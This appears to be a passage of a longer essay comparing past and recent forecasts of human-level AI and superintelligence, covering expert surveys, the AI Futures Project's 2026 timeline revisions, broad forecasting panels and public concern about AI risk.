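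Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all relied on the growth of computing power, which continued. That growth wasn't enough to meet Moravec's first predicted date, because in 2010 nobody knew how to turn fast computers into humanlike ones. Vinge's predicted range hasn't been proved wrong so far, and it ends in four years.

Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 looks much more plausible now than when he published it. Around that time, the organisers of a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 41% of the 123 who answered said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Kurzweil could still be wrong, but it is now much harder to defend the view that machines will never do this.

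He extrapolated in the same way for nanotechnology, with worse results. In The Futurist, he calculated that the working parts of machines were shrinking by a factor of more than four per decade in each dimension, and he expected most electronics to have parts under 100 nanometres by the 2020s. That forecast was about right, but he had no comparable trend to extend for assemblers.

His date for genetics concerned health and long life, not intelligence. People who have studied genetic enhancement closely have been more careful. Shulman and Bostrom, for example, expected no drastic effects from embryo selection alone within 50 years. Genetics has no string of failed superintelligence forecasts, mainly because hardly anyone made them.

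### What AI researchers expected

A list of famous forecasts probably contains too many bold ones, because people remember those. Surveys reduce this problem by asking many people the same question, but their results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broad human-like ability), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions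 was 10% within two years of such a machine existing, and 75% within thirty years.

These figures are skewed towards the views of enthusiasts. The AGI group had a response rate of 65%, compared with 29% for the most cited authors and 10% for the Greek association, and supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Its median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of the milestone was 90%, compared with 50% for the most cited authors.

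Respondents could also pick, from a list, as many approaches as they liked that might contribute most. Whole brain emulation was chosen by 29% overall, 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which together produced today's AI, each got only 35% to 40%. Genetic enhancement and assemblers were not on the list, so the poll didn't measure what experts thought of them.

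AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest series of surveys. The group defines its main milestone as the point when unaided machines can outperform people at every task.

| Survey | Respondents | Year by which the milestone has a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey run in 2019, also gave 2060 for a very similar milestone. The forecast date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between the two.

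In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. Researchers gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. At least one must be badly wrong, and the survey doesn't show which.

Analysing the survey answers adds more uncertainty. A respondent typically gives only three points, such as the years in which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. The choice of average also matters. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because some people chose dates centuries away.

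The survey question closest to Good's argument dates from the 2016 survey, published in 2017. The survey described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents rated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. In 2016, 29% said likely or quite likely, 21% said about even, and 50% said unlikely or quite unlikely. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was a 41–60% chance in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents were therefore divided about an intelligence explosion. But the question covered only the speed of progress, so someone could answer "likely" without expecting any machine to greatly exceed the best human minds.

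The newest survey in the series is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from 2024. One of its forecasts is already out of date. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven on that list.

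### How recent forecasts have turned out

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

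Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test but overestimated it on a programming test, where they expected a top score of 88% but the best model scored 81%. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

Bold public predictions have done worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks what it calls the loudest ones, and by September 2026 only one of the five it could settle had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Amodei's prediction came closer at his own company. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in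 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code by the middle of 2026.

Five predictions are too few for a success rate, and the site picks them for their prominence. Still, the two kinds of error are compatible. Typical forecasters have expected AI's test results to improve more slowly than they did, while the most publicised forecasters have expected the effects of such improvements too soon. A forecast of the singularity has to predict both the improvements and their effects correctly.

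### The forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The most prominent forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon come from the AI Futures Project. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to 75%.

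In November 2026 the group shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Such a system would come close to superintelligence, though Bostrom's definition requires it to exceed the best people *greatly*.

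They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Resulting date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July to December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
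| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. Several use data from a single company, and METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the forecasters most. They concluded from it that AI now multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. The low end of METR's range is a total speed-up of 1.3, with 80% of it due to AI. That would put AI's multiplier at only about 1.2 and make the case for 2027 much weaker.

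Even the most aggressive version of the group's previous model also gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. A surprise this large is a reason to doubt the model as well as to bring the dates forward. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

This was their third revision towards earlier dates in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then moved the group's dates slightly earlier. Forecasters who take in evidence promptly should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that they were reacting too slowly, though three is a short run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly,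 There’s No Time*, similarly complains that many people needed METR's report to believe what the companies were already saying.

Others have also brought their forecasts forward. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He adds that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews helped popularise the case for slow progress in 2025, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

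### The case for a longer wait

Larger groups of forecasters give much later dates. The newest survey of a broad panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), conducted in April and May. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is less demanding than superintelligence. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and superforecasters gave a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

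Panellists were predicting when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives. Such wording is easy to misread. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported an earlier result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but panellists had estimated what share of the panel would say that such progress had happened. The institute corrected the report after criticism.

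The panel also answered before METR's assessment and the autumn's mathematical results. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Experts would probably give earlier dates if asked again, but only a very large change would move the date from 2050 to near 2027.

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, finds recent AI progress impressive but set out reasons for caution in July 2026. Programming, the work AI does best, is only one part of AI research. As AI takes over the coding, staff spend more of their time on the rest, and AI's ability to do some of that messy, long-running work could lag many years behind its coding. Wiblin considers the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

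His figures also show how misleading a short trend can be. Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annual rate of 8,400%, which clearly cannot continue, since revenue would then equal world output in early 2028. The AI Futures Project's extrapolations cover similarly short periods. They face no such obvious limit, but they could also fail before they reach a superhuman researcher.

Opinion in the industry also changes quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that they were transforming his profession. Opinion could presumably change back just as quickly.

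Quiggin's claim that superhuman AI is always 20 years away has some historical support. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. That pattern is a good reason to distrust a forecast of 2050, but less of a reason to distrust one of 2027, which doesn't put superhuman AI decades away. If companies still depend on their human researchers at the end of 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, the AI Futures Project will have been clearly wrong.

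### Who forecasts superintelligence by another route

None of these forecasters gives a date for superintelligence through nanotechnology or genetics. Kurzweil comes closest in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he keeps his dates of 2029 and 2045 and expects nanobots to connect people's brains to computers during the 2030s. But the computers would supply most of the extra intelligence, so even his forecast now depends on AI arriving first.

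Supporters of genetic enhancement mostly argue about what people should do and rarely predict what will happen. Millidge comes closest to giving a date. He estimates that developing the technology and raising the children would take 40 to 50 years, and gives this as a reason not to rely on enhancement. On that estimate, the first enhanced adults would appear between about 2065 and 2075, 15 to 25 years after the expert panel's median date for AGI.

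The lack of forecasts for nanotechnology and genetic engineering is weak evidence in itself, because professional AI forecasters mostly know about AI, and surveys of AI researchers don't include questions about embryo editing. But forecasters who expected a breakthrough in assemblers or embryo editing would have good reason to publish a date, as Kurzweil did in 2006.

### How widely people share the concern

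In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and political opponents such as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a milder statement, *Pacing the frontier*, which Wiblin describes as a call for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development.

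The two lists show that the worry is not confined to one political camp or to outsiders. We can't tell from them how common it is, because people who disagree don't sign. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to a date, since someone could want to ban something they don't expect for 50 years.

Random samples are better for measuring how common a view is. Our World in Data reported in November 2026 that 73% of Americans in a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But "somewhat concerned" is a broad answer that someone who thought the chance was 2% might reasonably choose. The question was also about AI rather than superintelligence, so some respondents may have been thinking of autonomous weapons or terrorists using AI to design a virus.

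The public is also gloomier than the forecasters about AI in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. But the public expected slower technical progress. It predicted that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2037, while the experts predicted 2030. Much of the public's concern therefore can't come from expecting superintelligence sooner than experts do.

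Public worry doesn't make a technology more feasible, and most worried people have no evidence beyond what they have heard from a few experts and companies. But public opinion can affect when the technology arrives. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and a government might do so if most of the public were worried.
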